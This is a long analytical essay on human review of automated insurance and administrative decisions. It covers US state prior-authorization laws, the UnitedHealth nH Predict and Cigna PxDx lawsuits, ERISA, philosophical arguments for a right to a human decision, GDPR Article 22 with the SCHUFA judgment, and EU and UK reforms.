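Suppose the truck driver lives in California, where *California SB 1120* (2024) governs how insurers and the firms they hire review requests. His doctor sends the firm a billing code for the heart scan, a diagnosis and some notes. The software compares these with the insurer's criteria. The law requires it to use the driver's own medical history and the circumstances his doctor describes, and bars it from relying solely on data about a group of patients.

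If the request fits the criteria closely enough, the software approves it and no clinician looks at it. Stacie Sutter, the billing executive quoted earlier, told TechTarget that her company and a national insurer now both automate their side of radiology requests, and that answers come back within an hour. She puts the success rate at 92%.

If the request doesn't fit, the software routes it to a clinician. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent to evaluate the clinical issues, may refuse it. The reviewer must consider the driver's history, his individual circumstances and his doctor's recommendation. The firm must decide within five business days of getting the information it needs, or within 72 hours if a longer wait could endanger the driver's life or health. The firm can take longer if it needs an expert's opinion or another test, but it must tell the driver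 and his doctor why, and when to expect a decision.

If she refuses, the firm must tell the doctor within 24 hours and write to the driver within two business days. The letter gives the clinical reasons, the criteria and instructions for filing a grievance. The doctor's letter must also include the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible. Neither letter has to mention that software picked out the request, although the driver can ask for the firm's written policies, which must cover its use of such tools.

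### How the state laws differ

California's law took effect in January 2025, according to Law360's *A Look At Calif.'s New AI Law For Health Insurers*, and other states have since passed their own. The Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025) and the AI rule in the Iowa General Assembly's *House File 2635* (2026) have applied since July 2026. The Georgia General Assembly's *Senate Bill 444* (2026) and the Utah Legislature's *Health Insurance Preauthorization Amendments* (2026) take effect in January 2027. Oklahoma's House Bill 3675 appears to have stalled. LegiPlex's *Oklahoma House Bill HB3675* (2026) lists its introduction and referral to committee but no vote, and National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026) still listed it as pending in July. In the table, the Oklahoma bill's contents come from LegiPlex and Mondaq (2026), and the other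 measures' contents come from their own texts.

| Measure | Who reviews a refusal | Must the judgment be independent? | May AI be the sole basis? | What the insurer must record or disclose | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | A licensed physician or competent health professional | Not in those words, but software may not "supplant" clinicians' decisions | No; software may not deny, delay or modify care for medical necessity | Reasons to patient and doctor; reviewer's name to the doctor; AI use in written policies | Since January 1, 2025 |
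| Arizona HB 2175 | The insurer's medical director, case by case | Yes | No; the director may not rely solely on any other source | Nothing in this law | Since July 1, 2026 |
| Iowa HF 2635 | From 2027, a clinician in the same or a similar specialty | Not stated | No | From 2027, signed reasons and the reviewer's qualifications, to the doctor; nothing on AI use | AI rule since July 1, 2026; the rest from January 1, 2027 |
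| Georgia SB 444 | A qualified human reviewer, with a "clinical peer" taking part | AI may not supersede the peer's judgment | No express ban, but AI may not issue a refusal before the review | Nothing in this law | From January 1, 2027 |
| Utah SB 319 | Someone who knows the condition or consults a specialist who does | Yes, unless the reviewer consults a specialist | No; the reviewer may not rely solely on any other source | AI use, to the state, doctors, patients and the public | From January 1, 2027 |
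| Washington SB 5395 | A licensed physician or health professional | Not stated | No | Reviewer's credentials to patient and doctor; share of refusals aided by AI, to the state | Since June 11, 2026 |
| Oklahoma HB 3675 | A qualified human professional | No | No; a person must review the refusal first | Reasons and appeal rights; nothing on AI use | Not enacted |

A ban on AI as the "sole" basis for a refusal requires little of the reviewer. Until 2027, Iowa's AI rule doesn't specify who the reviewer must be or what she must do. A doctor who reads only the software's summary and clicks "confirm" has arguably satisfied the rule, and automation bias makes her likely to confirm the refusal.

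Arizona and Utah try to prevent this by requiring independent medical judgment. An earlier version of the Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025) would have banned the use of AI to deny claims. The law as passed never mentions AI, so it also stops a medical director from simply adopting the recommendation of a nurse or an outside firm. But it is hard to enforce, because a regulator can't easily tell whether a doctor thought for herself. Washington and California list what the reviewer must consider, which is easier to check because a computer log can show whether she opened the patient's records. Arizona does require insurers to keep internal records of which medical director was responsible for a refusal, according to ResourcePro's *Arizona Clarifies 2025 Health Insurance Denial Rules*, though the director no longer has to sign the refusal.

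California's ban probably differs little from Washington's, although it looks the strictest. The law was written with the expectation that insurers will use software in these reviews, so a program can probably still recommend a refusal as long as a clinician makes the decision.

An earlier version of the Georgia General Assembly's *Senate Bill 444* (2026) barred refusals based solely on AI. Legislators replaced that ban with a requirement for human review. The preamble still describes a ban on decisions based solely on AI, and Becker's *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026) summarises the law that way, but the operative text no longer contains that ban.

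The California, Utah and Washington laws set deadlines for decisions, but none of the enacted laws sets a minimum time for the reviewer to spend on each decision. A Pennsylvania bill would go further than most of these laws. According to Mondaq, it would require the reviewer to go through the patient's records, document her assessment and exercise judgment independent of the AI's recommendation. National Law Review reports that legislators had tabled the bill by May 2026.

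### Whom the rule favours

The one-sided rule favours the patient because the reviewer sees only the requests that the software proposes to refuse, so she can change its answer only in his favour. If she overturns a justified refusal, it costs the insurer money, but the patient gets the treatment he asked for. No patient gets a worse answer than the software would have given by itself, though some wait longer.

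The rule also saves reviewers' time. In 2023, Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run for people on Medicare, decided nearly 50 million prior authorization requests and refused 3.2 million, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, in the advocacy newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered. If software had approved the rest by itself, clinicians would have needed to review only about one request in sixteen.

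There is a good argument for reviewing only refusals. An insurer loses money when it pays for a needless scan, so it has a reason to catch that error even without a law. When it wrongly refuses a scan, it saves money and the patient bears the harm.

But wrongful approvals also hurt people other than the insurer. The insurer can pass the cost on in premiums, and policyholders can't tell how much of what they pay goes to unnecessary care. Patients can suffer too. A needless heart scan may expose the driver to radiation, or turn up something harmless that leads to a riskier test. He wanted the scan, so he won't contest the approval, and the only doctor who has considered whether he needs it is the one who ordered it.

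### Who decides what the reviewer sees

A rule that covers only refusals also lets the software determine which requests clinicians review. Suppose the firm's software approves 800 of 1,000 requests and sends the other 200 to clinicians, who refuse 30% of them, or 60. The firm then makes the software stricter, so that it sends clinicians another 100 requests. These are stronger, and clinicians refuse only 15% of them, which raises total refusals from 60 to 75. Clinicians still make every refusal, by the same standards as before, but 15 more patients go without treatment because the firm changed a setting. A firm could increase refusals in this way with an adjustable algorithm like EviCore's.

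Insurers reply that AI does not refuse care. UnitedHealth's chief financial officer, Wayne DeVeydt, told reporters this in July, according to TechTarget. Where a one-sided law applies and the insurer obeys it, this is true of the final decision. The reply would also answer the worry about routing if clinicians would have approved everything that the software approves, because the software would then save time without changing any outcomes. In the example, the software does change outcomes, because clinicians would have refused some of the requests it originally approved.

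Sutter says that physicians used to check random samples of approved requests, but now examine the cases that the software has singled out. Her company works for hospitals and doctors, who want insurers to pay, so she is not a neutral source. She doesn't accuse the physicians of bias, but a clinician who sees only doubtful requests may come to expect a reason to refuse. Insurers could test for this by adding some automatically approved requests, unmarked, to the clinicians' queue.

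Doctors bear some of the burden of routing too. They often don't know what the software looks for, because insurers treat it as proprietary. They can spend time adding clinical detail that may not help, or send the usual paperwork and run a higher risk of delay or refusal.

Sutter wants insurers to publish their rates of approval, refusal and reversal on appeal, separately for requests that software routes to clinicians and for the rest. Washington's law requires some similar reporting. Each year, larger insurers must report what percentage of their refusals were "aided by" AI, and which treatments they most often refuse at first and then approve on appeal. But the reporting section doesn't define "aided". If routing counts, an insurer that screens every request with AI would report 100%, and regulators would learn very little from that figure.

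Most of these laws also require a clinician only for refusals based on medical necessity. If software rejects a request for a scan because a form is incomplete, the law may not require anyone to review the refusal, even though the patient still goes without the scan. Utah, however, makes insurers count such refusals separately.

### nH Predict and Cigna's bulk denials

Plaintiffs suing UnitedHealth and Cigna allege that clinicians had little real part in the insurers' refusals. The UnitedHealth case, which began in November 2023, concerns nH Predict, a program that compares a patient with a database of about six million others and estimates how many days of care the patient should need after an illness or injury. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man who broke his leg and ankle. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation,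 and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

The complaint alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed against these refusals, and that those who did won about 90% of the time. The widely quoted "90% error rate" comes from this allegation and covers only the refusals that patients challenged. On the plaintiffs' figures, 10,000 refusals would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals, and nobody would review the other 9,980. Those refusals might be sounder on average if people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, or less sound if the sickest patients can't manage an appeal.

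High reversal rates are also not unique to nH Predict. According to the newsletter, federal investigators examined appeals over refused stays in skilled nursing facilities and found that patients won about 95% of them. Patients won 97% where the request had been handled by naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary that built nH Predict. This suggests that insurers refuse too much nursing care in general, and is weak evidence that the algorithm makes the problem worse.

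The claim about staff is more serious. According to the newsletter, naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the program's prediction, and staff who missed it risked discipline. If so, even well-qualified staff had very little authority to reach a different result, and their review was not meaningful.

No court has yet decided whether the allegations against UnitedHealth are true. A federal judge in Minnesota let some of the claims proceed in February 2025, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. These claims rest on contract law rather than on any law about AI. Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* explains that UnitedHealthcare's plan documents said clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. The plaintiffs say the company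 broke this promise.

According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Amend Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2025), UnitedHealth asked to limit the first round of evidence to whether it had used nH Predict "in place of physician medical directors" when it refused the named plaintiffs' care. The judge declined to divide the case. In March 2026 the court ordered the company to hand over internal records, including records on whether it designed the technology to override doctors' clinical judgment, as Albarazi (2026) reports in *UnitedHealth Must Reveal Nitty-Gritty In Claim Denial AI Case*.

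The court has not certified a class. Certification would let the plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, gave them until September 14, 2026 to disclose expert evidence on certification. In August, *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) opposed UnitedHealth's attempt to add a "filed-rate" defence, the argument that a court may not award damages that would in effect change premiums filed with a regulator. Humana, which also used nH Predict, faces a similar suit.

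The Cigna case concerns a system called PxDx. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, the complaint alleges that PxDx let Cigna's doctors deny claims in batches, at about one a second. If that is true, doctors were formally making the decisions, and a law requiring only a human signature would have changed nothing. California's present rule, which also covers claims for treatment already received, would be much harder to satisfy, because nobody can consider a patient's medical history in a second. Hoff (2026), in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*, reports that on October 30, 2026, the plaintiffs asked a federal court in California to certify a class of 3 million people. Certifying the class would not decide whether Cigna did anything wrong.

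### Patients whom state laws do not reach

Washington State has one of the most detailed laws on AI and refusals, but it does not apply to the Medicare coverage of Keith Magnuson, the Seattle man who failed three times to get approval for a steroid injection. The law covers private insurers and the state's health plans for public employees, while Medicare is a federal programme. A federal pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) screens requests like his in six states.

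WISeR extends prior authorization in a part of Medicare that has rarely used it. In 2023, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered, traditional Medicare made fewer than 400,000 such decisions, about one for every hundred people it covers, while Medicare Advantage plans made almost two per person. As its name indicates, the pilot is meant to prevent wrongful approvals, which a review of refusals alone misses. TechTarget reports that critics object to its low approval rates and to possible incentives to deny care. A low approval rate could mean that the pilot is stopping a lot of unnecessary treatment or refusing treatment people need, and only a check of the refused cases could show which. If the companies that run the software earn more when they refuse more, doctors who work for them have the same conflict of interest as the doctor at the driver's insurer.

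A larger gap in state protection comes from ERISA, the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974, which governs the benefits that private employers provide and overrides state laws that relate to employee benefit plans. States can still regulate insurance that an employer buys for its workers. But many large employers are self-insured, meaning they pay for their workers' care themselves and hire an insurer only to administer the plan. State insurance rules generally don't apply to those plans. A new Illinois law on insurers that use software to reduce doctors' claims expressly excludes self-insured plans, according to Becker's.

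ERISA also restricts what a patient can win in court. Monahan (2026), in *An Innovative Solution for Robo-Denials*, calls its remedies "notoriously limited". If the driver's plan falls under ERISA and wrongly refuses the scan, he can usually sue for the scan or its cost, but not for compensation if he has a heart attack that the scan would have prevented. A wrongful refusal may then cost the plan little more than an approval would have, so the plan has less reason to pay for careful review.

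Monahan discusses a proposal by the law professor Jennifer Oliva to get around ERISA by regulating the software as a product. A specialised state office would have to validate a coverage algorithm before a vendor could sell it, and monitoring would continue afterwards, much as the Food and Drug Administration treats high-risk medical devices. Oliva argues that product safety laws apply generally, and that ERISA does not displace them just because benefit plans buy the products. The duties would fall on the vendor, so an algorithm would have to meet the same standard whichever plan used it.

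Oliva's proposal could also address routing, because an office that tests the software can examine which requests the software approves and which it sends for review. A rule about who signs refusals doesn't assign that task to anyone. Oliva concedes that courts might interpret ERISA broadly enough to block part of her proposal. If they do, she expects state regulation to cover most other plans, including Medicare Advantage and the insurance that employers buy, but it would not cover workers in self-insured plans.

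## The right to a human decision

Suppose a state office tested an insurer's coverage software, as Oliva proposes, and found it more accurate than the insurer's doctors. The insurer would no longer need doctors to catch errors, at least on average. Some philosophers and lawyers think the truck driver would still have a right to a person's decision on his request. They argue that he deserves to be judged as an individual, that someone must give him reasons and answer for them, and that leaving him to a machine offends his dignity.

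An argument for this right is really about accuracy if it no longer holds once the machine makes fewer mistakes than people do. It also matters whether a hurried reviewer who signs what the software suggests would satisfy the argument, because many deployers provide no other kind of human decision.

### Judging the individual and not the class

Statistical software decides about one person by generalising from others. A low score for the driver's request means that scans of people with similar records seldom found anything. In *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (2020), Reuben Binns argues that only human judgment can provide individual justice, the idea that a decision-maker should assess each case on its own merits without generalising from earlier ones. The Dutch data protection authority (AP) cites him in *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft on human review,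 which says that algorithms reflect general patterns while reviewers attend to individual circumstances. In one of its examples, an algorithm flags a warehouse worker as underperforming because he clocked in later than his colleagues, and a reviewer notices that he had a dentist's appointment that day.

That example is about accuracy after all. The reviewer did better because she knew about the dentist appointment, and the software could use that information too if the employer connected its calendar to it. People also generalise, as a doctor does when she relies on her earlier patients to judge that breathless smokers of fifty usually need a scan.

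A better version of the argument concerns people whose circumstances nobody foresaw. A doctor can decide that a fact matters even if she has never seen it before, whereas a scoring program can use only the kinds of facts its designers gave it. A language model that reads the whole file can do some of this too, so the contrast is weaker than it was when Binns wrote. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 requests for scans, 100 are unusual. The software decides 98% of the ordinary requests correctly but only 20% of the unusual ones, while doctors decide 90% of the ordinary requests and 70% of the unusual ones correctly.

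| Who decides | Ordinary requests decided correctly (of 900) | Unusual requests decided correctly (of 100) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 882 | 20 | 902 |
| Doctors | 810 | 70 | 880 |
| Software for ordinary requests, doctors for unusual ones | 882 | 70 | 952 |

The software is more accurate overall, but a patient with an unusual condition can fairly complain that it was never likely to get his case right. Letting doctors decide everything would give 50 more of these patients a correct answer, but it would also lead to 72 more mistakes about ordinary patients. It would be better for doctors to decide only the unusual requests. The software often can't identify those requests, but the patient or his own doctor sometimes can. The argument therefore supports a right to ask for a human decision more strongly than a rule that a person must decide every case.

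If the software were also better than doctors at the unusual requests, the argument would lose most of its force. The argument also calls for more than a reviewer with two minutes and a summary of the same data, because she sees only what the software has already used. The AP takes a similar view of the law, under which a decision may still count as solely automated if reviewers have no room to consider facts that the algorithm leaves out.

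### Someone to answer for the reasons

John Tasioulas, in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* (2023), complains that debates about replacing judges with AI concentrate on whether the results would be correct and neglect values of process such as explainability and answerability. If the firm tells the driver that it refused the scan because he hasn't had a simpler test, he can take the test. Software can print that reason too, but it can't answer for it. A doctor may have to defend the reason to the driver's own physician, admit that it was a bad one, or explain herself to a licensing board.

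This argument applies even when the software is right. A correct refusal without reasons still leaves the driver unsure whether to take another test, pay for the scan himself or stop worrying. It is less clear that the argument requires a person to make each decision. When a speed camera catches someone, perhaps no officer has considered their case, but few people think this wrongs them. The police answer for how the camera works, and a court will hear any objection. The firm's medical director could likewise publish the criteria for scans and defend them. But the comparison fails if nobody at the firm can explain why the software applied the criteria to the driver as it did, because the director could then answer for the choice to use the software but not for the refusal.

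The reasons people give are less reliable than they look, since a doctor may refuse a patient on a hunch and come up with the reason afterwards. Even so, giving a reason commits the doctor to it. If she writes that the patient needs an exercise test first, and the test result is abnormal, she can't easily refuse him again for the same reason.

A hurried reviewer signs a reason that the software wrote. In California, the driver's doctor can call the reviewer directly, but she may have to work out during the call why she refused. Having to give reasons can even push her towards the machine's answer. The AP describes a recruiter who interviews an applicant and finds that he lacks leadership, although an algorithm scored him 9 for leadership based on his cover letter. The recruiter can't explain an impression as precisely as a number, and may start to doubt the impression. A deployer that makes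 reviewers justify overriding the algorithm, but not agreeing with it, encourages them to agree.

### Dignity and meeting a person

Meg Leta Jones, in *The right to a human in the loop* (2017), traces the European right to a human decision back to a concern for dignity, on the view that a decision made wholly by machine treats a person as an object. She contrasts this with an American tendency to value automation as fair and objective. Van Kolfschooten, who writes about patients' rights, worries that automated decisions in medicine will reduce people to numbers because software lacks empathy. Koulu, in *Proceduralizing control and discretion* (2020), holds that part of what people want from a court is to be heard by another human being. Tasioulas adds that human judgment involves reciprocity, because a judge is a fellow citizen who lives under the same law as the defendant she sentences.

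Of the three arguments, this one depends least on accuracy, but accuracy can still outweigh it when the two conflict. In the table, doctors who decide every request make 22 more mistakes than the software does. Someone who insists on human decisions for the sake of dignity has to justify those mistakes to the patients concerned, and wrongly refusing a patient a heart scan is also disrespectful.

The argument also covers some decisions better than others. Hardly anyone feels degraded when a cash machine refuses a withdrawal. But a parole board that keeps someone in prison expresses an opinion of that person, and it seems wrong to leave that to a system that may have no opinions. Many decisions about treatment and insurance fall between these cases. People also disagree about what is respectful. Someone who has to describe a sexual problem or ask for welfare benefits may find a machine less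 humiliating than a stranger. Tasioulas himself does not conclude that AI could never properly replace a judge.

A doctor who signs the refusal without seeing the driver can't give him that encounter, and she may not have time to exercise much judgment. Koulu cites Antoinette Rouvroy's suggestion that the pauses and apparent inefficiencies of court procedure give judges room for discretion. A two-minute limit leaves the doctor no such room. If she only clicked "confirm" and the firm tells the driver that a doctor considered his case, the firm also misleads him.

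### Two objections to the right, and a reply

Aziz Huq, in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), rejects a general right of this kind. He thinks its defenders expect too much of people, who also sort others into classes, misreport their reasons and make prejudiced mistakes. Someone who avoids the algorithm may get a worse decision-maker. Huq proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead. Calibration ordinarily means that predictions match results, so about 70% of the scans rated 70% likely to show disease do show it. Huq uses the word more broadly, to include due process, privacy and equality. The right he proposes would help the driver if the software were inaccurate or biased, but it wouldn't let the driver talk to a person.

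In a 2026 paper also called *The Right to a Human Decision*, Jeremias Adams-Prassl examines the right's purposes, from accurate decisions to dignity, and concludes that it has failed on all of them. He still wants the law to protect human agency in other ways, by involving people "before, after, and above the loop" and providing better means to frame and contest automated decisions. For the driver, this could mean that patients help set the criteria before the firm uses the software, that a medical director can withdraw it, and that someone gives him a proper hearing after a refusal.

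The best reply is to accept much of the evidence about reviewers but argue that a right that fails in practice may need better enforcement. The right to a fair trial still matters in countries where some judges take bribes. Whether to enforce the right to a human decision or replace it depends on why it fails. If reviewers lack time and information, deployers can give them more. If people struggle to correct the software's errors even under good conditions, as the physicians did in the heart-sound experiment, enforcement won't make them reliable checkers. They could still listen, give reasons and answer for them without being more accurate than the software.

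Adams-Prassl's alternatives also bring back part of the right, because someone has to hear the driver when he contests the refusal. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, argues that the final judge of an automated decision could not logically be another layer of automation. That is too strong, since a second, better program could correct the first one's mistakes. But a second program couldn't be held accountable for the decision or give the driver a hearing before another person. Much of the dispute is therefore about when a person should be involved. The arguments for a human decision are good reasons to have a person hear objections and to use human judgment where a decision expresses an opinion of someone's character, but they are weaker reasons to involve a person in every routine case.

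### Article 22 step by step

The best-known legal version of the right is Article 22 of the GDPR. Its precursors include a 1978 French law that barred courts from assessing people's behaviour by automated means alone. Suppose the truck driver lives in Germany and has private health insurance.

The article applies only to a decision that is based solely on automated processing of personal data and has legal or similarly significant effects for someone. A refusal to pay for a heart scan very probably has such effects. But if a doctor takes a meaningful part in the decision, the article doesn't apply. Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a law firm's report on the British version of these rules, points out that human review therefore has two roles. It determines whether a decision is solely automated, and the deployer must also provide it to comply with the law. A doctor who decides the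 driver's request with the software's help has the first role, and a doctor who hears his complaint about an automated refusal has the second.

If no person takes a meaningful part, the insurer needs one of three exceptions:

- The automated decision is necessary to make or carry out a contract with the affected person.
- EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's rights and interests.
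- The person has given explicit consent.

Germany has used the second exception for insurers. Section 37 of its Federal Data Protection Act lets them automate decisions about benefits under a policy if they grant the person's request. They may automate a refusal only when they apply binding rules on fees for medical treatment, and the person can then demand human intervention. This resembles the American rule that software may approve care but not refuse it. Article 22 doesn't distinguish between approvals and refusals.

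A deployer that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express his point of view and contest the decision. So if the driver consents to an automated decision and is refused, he can still ask for a doctor. A deployer that relies on a national law must follow the safeguards in that law.

Article 22(4) sets stricter terms for sensitive data, including data about health, ethnic origin and religion. A deployer may base an automated decision on such data only with the person's explicit consent to that use or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and it needs suitable safeguards in both cases. An insurer can hardly judge a request for a heart scan without health data, so it can't rely on the contract alone, even if it could show that automation was necessary.

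### The SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 gives people a "right not to be subject to" an automated decision. Lawyers long disagreed about whether this forbade such decisions or only let people object to them. The EU's Court of Justice answered the question in December 2023, in case C-634/21 (*SCHUFA*).

SCHUFA is a German company that rates people's creditworthiness. It gave a bank an unfavourable score for a loan applicant, whom the court calls OQ, and the bank refused the loan. OQ asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that it had made no decision, because it only supplied a number and the bank decided what to do with it.

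The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused consumer loans when the score was too low. SCHUFA's interpretation would also have left applicants without protection. The bank couldn't explain the score because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. SCHUFA knew, but would have had no duties under Article 22 because, on its interpretation, it hadn't made a decision.

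The court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which a deployer can break even if the affected person never invokes it. Mike (2026), in *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*, calls it a qualified prohibition because it has exceptions. A prohibition covers every automated refusal, whereas a right to object would help hardly anyone if people challenge refusals as rarely as the plaintiffs suing UnitedHealth allege. When an exception allows an automated decision, however, the person still has to ask for human intervention afterwards.

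The judgment could apply to a reviewer who works with a recommendation. If the driver's insurer buys automated recommendations from another company, and the insurer's doctor confirms almost all of them, a court might treat the recommendation as the decision. It might be more reluctant to do so if the insurer ran the software itself, because one firm would then have both the information and the duties that were split between SCHUFA and the bank.

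Van Kolfschooten describes diagnostic software that classifies most images by itself and shows a health professional only the borderline ones. If nobody looks at the other images later, the software alone has decided about those patients. It is harder to classify a tool that labels a skin lesion benign or malignant while a doctor looks at the same picture. A doctor who nearly always agrees with the tool may be deferring to it, or may see the same thing. To tell the difference, courts have to look at what the reviewer does. They can't rely on how often the two agree, since even a perfect reviewer would agree 98% of the time with software that is right 98% of the time.

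### Telling meaningful review from a token gesture

The 2017 EU guidelines on automated decisions require a reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the result. As Levitina explains, the guidelines also expect the reviewer to consider more than the machine's output, and they warn deployers not to use superficial human involvement to avoid the law.

The AP's draft turns these standards into practical questions for deployers, including whether the reviewer has or can get information that the algorithm lacks, and whether she can correct or disregard the algorithm's data. For example, she might see that a suspiciously large sum comes from a misplaced comma, or that someone left an address blank because the authorities protect it. The draft also covers her workload, her authority and the order in which she sees information. It doesn't assume that more human discretion is always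 better, since reviewers have their own biases and a request for more information can itself burden the affected person.

The AP also warns that the deployer's interests can interfere with human review. In its example, a firm that assesses claims for insurers tells its reviewers and algorithm designers not to side with policyholders too often. The reviewers may have full formal power to approve claims but little freedom to do so. NaviHealth's reported target for rehabilitation stays would raise the same problem.

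The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, is also sceptical of reviewers' formal authority in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). Reviewers may fear the consequences of overriding a recommendation that later proves right, or feel unqualified to challenge it. The EDPS cites police in Durham, England, who used a program called HART to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the program. Where reviewers rely heavily on recommendations, the EDPS wants deployers to presume that the system is automated and oversee it accordingly.

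The EDPS defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the system's decisions. This standard is demanding because even a careful reviewer can make a good system's decisions less accurate. Her review could have the authority and competence that the 2017 guidelines require and still not meet the EDPS's definition. The EDPS says that its paper doesn't interpret the law, which is sensible because it is easier for a court to determine whether she had the power to change a result than whether she improved thousands of them. The definition also fits poorly with the arguments about dignity and reason-giving, because a reviewer can listen and explain without improving the result.

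Courts can examine the reviewers' work, as the Amsterdam Court of Appeal did in a ruling in April 2023. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* describes how four drivers challenged the deactivation of their accounts after Uber's systems flagged suspected fraud. Uber replied that its staff had reviewed the cases, and a lower court accepted its account that two employees had to agree before a driver lost his account. The appeal court called the human part little more than symbolic. Uber had not shown what qualifications and knowledge its reviewers had, and there was no sign that they had spoken to the drivers. Requiring a second reviewer to agree adds little if neither reviewer can judge the case. Speaking to the drivers also matters for more than accuracy, since without a conversation they had no chance to give their side to anyone.

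The court could examine the review behind the signatures because the drivers sued. Most people never learn enough to sue. Levitina points out that a deployer may decide that Article 22 doesn't apply because it has human reviewers, and then conclude that it needn't tell people about the automation either. People who don't know that software helped to decide their case have no reason to ask whether the review was real. Those who do know still have no say in who reviews their case or how well. Levitina wants deployers to disclose in every case that they use automation and how much the human contributes.

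### Changes in the EU and Britain

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital rules. The new text would replace the "right not to be subject to" an automated decision with a list of conditions under which a deployer may make one. The conditions are the three current exceptions with one important change: a deployer could call an automated decision necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it.

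This would give companies more certainty, because it is hard to prove that no human could do a job. But it would also weaken the word "necessary". Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who works for the digital rights campaign network EDRi, argues in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance* that automation could become lawful simply because a company had designed its service to depend on it. On her reading, a lender that dismissed its loan officers would strengthen its case for letting software decide.

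The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, seems less keen on the change. In February 2026 its presidency circulated a compromise text that, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22. The Council agreed its negotiating position on October 21, 2026 (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*, a summary by the Society for Computers & Law, lists a range of amendments to the GDPR but none to Article 22. This suggests, but does not prove, that the Council still wants to leave the article alone. The European Parliament had yet to adopt its own position, so negotiations between the two could not begin. Until they agree on a change, the present Article 22 applies, including the prohibition that the court found in it.

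Other parts of the Commission's package could make the article harder to enforce. *Workplace Data Abuses* reports on a study for the European Trade Union Institute by Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec, who applied the proposed amendments to four earlier workplace cases. They found that employers would have broader grounds to refuse workers' requests for their own data. An employer could argue, for instance, that a worker wanted evidence for an employment dispute. In a case related to the account deactivations, Uber drivers used such requests to learn about the company's automated systems. Workers who can't get this information will find it harder to show that a review was only symbolic.

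Britain has already replaced Article 22 of its version of the GDPR. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 substituted Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. Deployers can now automate most significant decisions without qualifying for one of the old exceptions, but they must tell the people affected about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask. The law firm Hogan Lovells contrasts this with the EU, where automated decisions remain forbidden by default.

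The British rules are stricter for sensitive data, including health data. A deployer needs either the person's explicit consent or a substantial public interest together with a contract or law that calls for the decision. A British bank can usually let software refuse a loan if it offers the safeguards, but a private health insurer would find it much harder to let software use medical records to refuse a scan without the patient's explicit consent.

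The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement, and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. Kennedys' *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars* advises companies to watch for such regulations and to keep clear records of their human review. The stricter the definition, the harder it would be for deployers to avoid the safeguards by having someone approve decisions after only a superficial review.

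Under the British reform, people subject to decisions based on ordinary data get human intervention mainly if they ask for it. This fits the argument from individual justice fairly well, since someone with an unusual case may know that a general rule suits him badly. The reform protects people less well if they don't understand the notice, can't explain what the software missed, or are too ill to object.

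## Protecting people other than the one decided about

A parent may not want anyone to review a reassuring risk score, so a right to human intervention that only she can invoke does not protect her child. In child protection, the reviewer works partly for the child and may have to act against the parent's wishes. A judge who considers a risk score before releasing a defendant has a similar task, because a mistake can hurt either the defendant or a future victim.

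Doctors limit antibiotic use for other people's sake too. Suppose a patient with a cold asks an online service for antibiotics and the software approves the request. The antibiotics won't help him, and unnecessary use helps resistant bacteria spread, so later patients bear most of the harm. He got what he wanted, so he won't complain. A rule like the one for American health insurers, which requires human review only for refusals, wouldn't send his case to a reviewer.

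If a transplant doctor overrides the allocation software to move her patient up the list, he gets a liver that would otherwise have gone to someone else. She may know something about her patient that isn't in the software's data, but she has probably never met the other patient. A patient's own doctor is often a good reviewer when only his interests are at stake, but she is badly placed to decide between him and a stranger.

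### Fifty spared families and ten exposed children

Suppose a tool recommends that a child protection agency investigate 300 families, and reviewers cancel 60 of the investigations. Fifty of those would have been needless, so canceling them spares 50 families an ordeal. The other ten were needed, and ten children stay in danger that an investigation would have ended.

The reviewers corrected 50 errors and made ten, so 40 more decisions are right. That makes the review a success by accuracy alone, as in the formula for error-catching, but this measure treats a needless visit from a social worker as equal to leaving a child with a violent parent. Let w be the harm of missing a needed investigation divided by the harm of carrying out a needless one. The review does more good than harm if 50 is greater than 10w, so w must be below 5.

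| Weight of a missed child (w) | Harm avoided | Harm added | Net effect of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 10 | 40 better |
| 5 | 50 | 50 | No difference |
| 20 | 50 | 200 | 150 worse |

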